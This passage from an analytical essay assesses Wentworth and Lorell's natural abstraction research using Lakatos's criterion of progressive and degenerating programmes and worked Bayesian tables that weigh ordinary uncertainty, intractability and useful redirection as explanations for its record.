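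The list is so long that something on it will probably get easier whether or not the theory is any good. Before the next major result, Wentworth and Lorell could name three problems that it should unblock and describe what progress on each would look like. If there were no progress on any of them within a couple of years, they would have a strong reason to look for a different bottleneck.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

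The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge research that keeps changing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), his proposal radically revised Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. Popper thought a theory was scientific only if observations could refute it. Lakatos preferred to judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme.

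Scientists in a research programme protect a hard core of central claims and adjust other assumptions when something goes wrong. *Imre Lakatos*, a summary on PhilPapers, explains that a programme is theoretically progressive if a new version of it makes at least one novel prediction, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if it doesn't progress in this way.

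*Lakatos, Imre* contrasts two attempts to reconcile a theory with contrary evidence. When Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, Newtonians kept the theory and proposed another planet. Astronomers could look for it, and they found Neptune. When fossils contradicted the belief that God had created the world in 4004 BC, Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the fossils too. His proposal removed the contradiction but predicted nothing new.

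The hard core of natural abstraction research is the hypothesis that different minds share concepts, and the belief that mathematics can identify them. The definitions around it have changed several times. When Wentworth moved from the Telephone Theorem to natural latents, he no longer needed infinite systems, could handle approximation, and could use any probabilistic model. Those changes answered known objections, which is useful but doesn't by itself show progress, since Gosse's idea also answered an objection.

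Natural latents did more than that, because they led to the theorem about translating between two minds, with an error bound that the older theory didn't have. Experiments can't refute the theorem itself, only the claim that real networks come close to satisfying its assumptions. That claim implies that researchers can work out one network's natural latents from another network's variables to within a stated error. Lakatos calls this kind of gain "excess empirical content" in *Science as Successful Prediction*. The step was therefore theoretically progressive, but it isn't yet empirically progressive because there are no published measurements in trained networks.

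The change to natural latents also had a drawback, because they don't provide a formula for the detailed states behind a summary. The maximum-entropy proof would have given one if it had been right. Lakatos argued that revising definitions after a proof fails is common in mathematics, but a theory about neural networks also has to be tested empirically.

His criterion can't yet be applied to the search for a "next foothold", because there is no new version of the theory. But the open questions can be compared with the earlier ones. In 2021, Wentworth described the field's confusion as not knowing which questions matter, which approximations work, what to ignore and how to divide up the problem. The table uses that description as a rough guide to whether each question has become more precise.

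| Open problem in 2025 | Earlier counterpart | Sharper? |
|---|---|---|
| How minds represent shared information | Part of the 2021 question about which abstractions a system has learned | Yes. Natural latents separate which information matters from how a system stores it |
| Laws that relate high-level quantities | No clear counterpart in the 2021 plan | Partly. Gas and circuit laws provide known answers to check against |
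| Generating realistic detail from a summary | The maximum-entropy form, which would have supplied a formula | No. The old answer failed, so the question is open again |
| Why box-and-line diagrams suit so many subjects | No clear counterpart in the 2021 plan | Partly. A proof could settle it, but the researchers haven't said exactly what to prove |
| How a network represents its surroundings | The convergence claim of 2021 | No. There is still no precise theorem to prove |

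The researchers have also reused some earlier work. Natural latents describe the same surviving information as the Telephone Theorem, and later results on clusters and large summaries build on natural latents. There is no comparable record of the researchers reusing the prototypes.

Lakatos's criterion has no deadline. A programme can degenerate for years and then recover, so its defenders can always ask for more time. An outsider who wants to judge the programme has to choose a date, and Wentworth's own estimate suggests the end of 2029. If researchers have measured natural latents in several trained networks by then and found small errors, the programme will have become empirically progressive.

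### Putting numbers on the three explanations

A reader can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far the record should change their view. They start with a probability for each explanation and multiply it by their estimate of how likely the observed pattern would be if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities.

The pattern has three parts: theory advanced, prototypes failed, and the researchers revised their goal. The numbers below are illustrative and represent a reader with moderate views. They rest on the simplifying assumption that the three parts are independent once the explanation is known.

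| Moderate reader | Ordinary uncertainty | Intractability | Useful redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that theory advances | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Chance that prototypes fail | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of a revised goal | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of the whole pattern | 7.2% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| New weight | 21% | 32% | 47% |

For ordinary uncertainty, the chance of the whole pattern is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 7.2%. Multiplying by its starting weight gives 3.6%. The corresponding figures for all three explanations add up to 16.9%, so the new weight for ordinary uncertainty is 3.6/16.9, or 21%.

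Useful redirection is favoured partly because a revised goal is almost part of its definition. This overstates the case for it, since researchers also revise their goals when they are stuck. A sceptic could correct for this by assigning a revised goal a higher probability under intractability. The sceptic might also argue that clever people can produce theorems in a hopeless programme, and that a good change of direction would have led to a working prototype by now.

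| Sceptic | Ordinary uncertainty | Intractability | Useful redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Chance that theory advances | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that prototypes fail | 30% | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of a revised goal | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of the whole pattern | 7.2% | 43.2% | 12.6% |
| New weight | 14% | 71% | 15% |

The moderate reader thinks intractability is about 0.7 times as likely as useful redirection, while the sceptic thinks it is 4.8 times as likely. Their views of the prototypes account for a factor of 2.5 in this sevenfold difference, their views of the theorems for 1.5, their starting weights for 1.4 and the revised goal for 1.3. The moderate reader puts the chance of failed prototypes under useful redirection at 50%, and the sceptic puts it at 20%. If the moderate reader adopted the sceptic's figure and changed nothing else, intractability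 would become the most likely explanation, at 44%.

These two readers disagree mainly about how soon a sound theory should work in practice. Someone who thinks it normally takes a decade can dismiss the failed prototypes, but someone who expects a rough demonstration within two or three years can't. The starting weights matter more for people with stronger opinions. Someone who agrees with the comparison to an economy might start with 50% on intractability, 30% on ordinary uncertainty and 20% on useful redirection. They would end up with 56% on intractability even if they used the moderate reader's other numbers.

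A good experiment could change the sceptic's mind. Suppose someone shows within three years that several different networks contain the same natural latents, with small errors. If the chance of this result is 40% under ordinary uncertainty, 5% under intractability and 50% under useful redirection, the result would lower the sceptic's weight on intractability from 71% to 22%. Three years without such a result would raise that weight only to 81%. The researchers therefore have much more to gain than to lose by running this kind of test and publishing the outcome.

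### Different explanations for different parts

The calculation assumes one explanation for the whole programme, but different parts may have different explanations. Ordinary uncertainty fits the search for a definition of shared information, where a proof failed but the researchers still found a better definition early. Useful redirection fits the choice of an alignment goal. Finding natural latents inside a large network may be intractable for two people with the present theory, and replacing an AI's goal may be even harder.

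An outsider who averages the chances of these parts will overestimate the plan's chance of success, because the plan needs all of them. Suppose Wentworth and Lorell have an 80% chance of completing the theory, a 70% chance of then finding a good goal that an AI can express, and a 15% chance of making the methods work on real networks if they do both. The average is 55%, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.15, or about 8%. They could make good progress on most of their problems and still be unlikely to carry out the plan.
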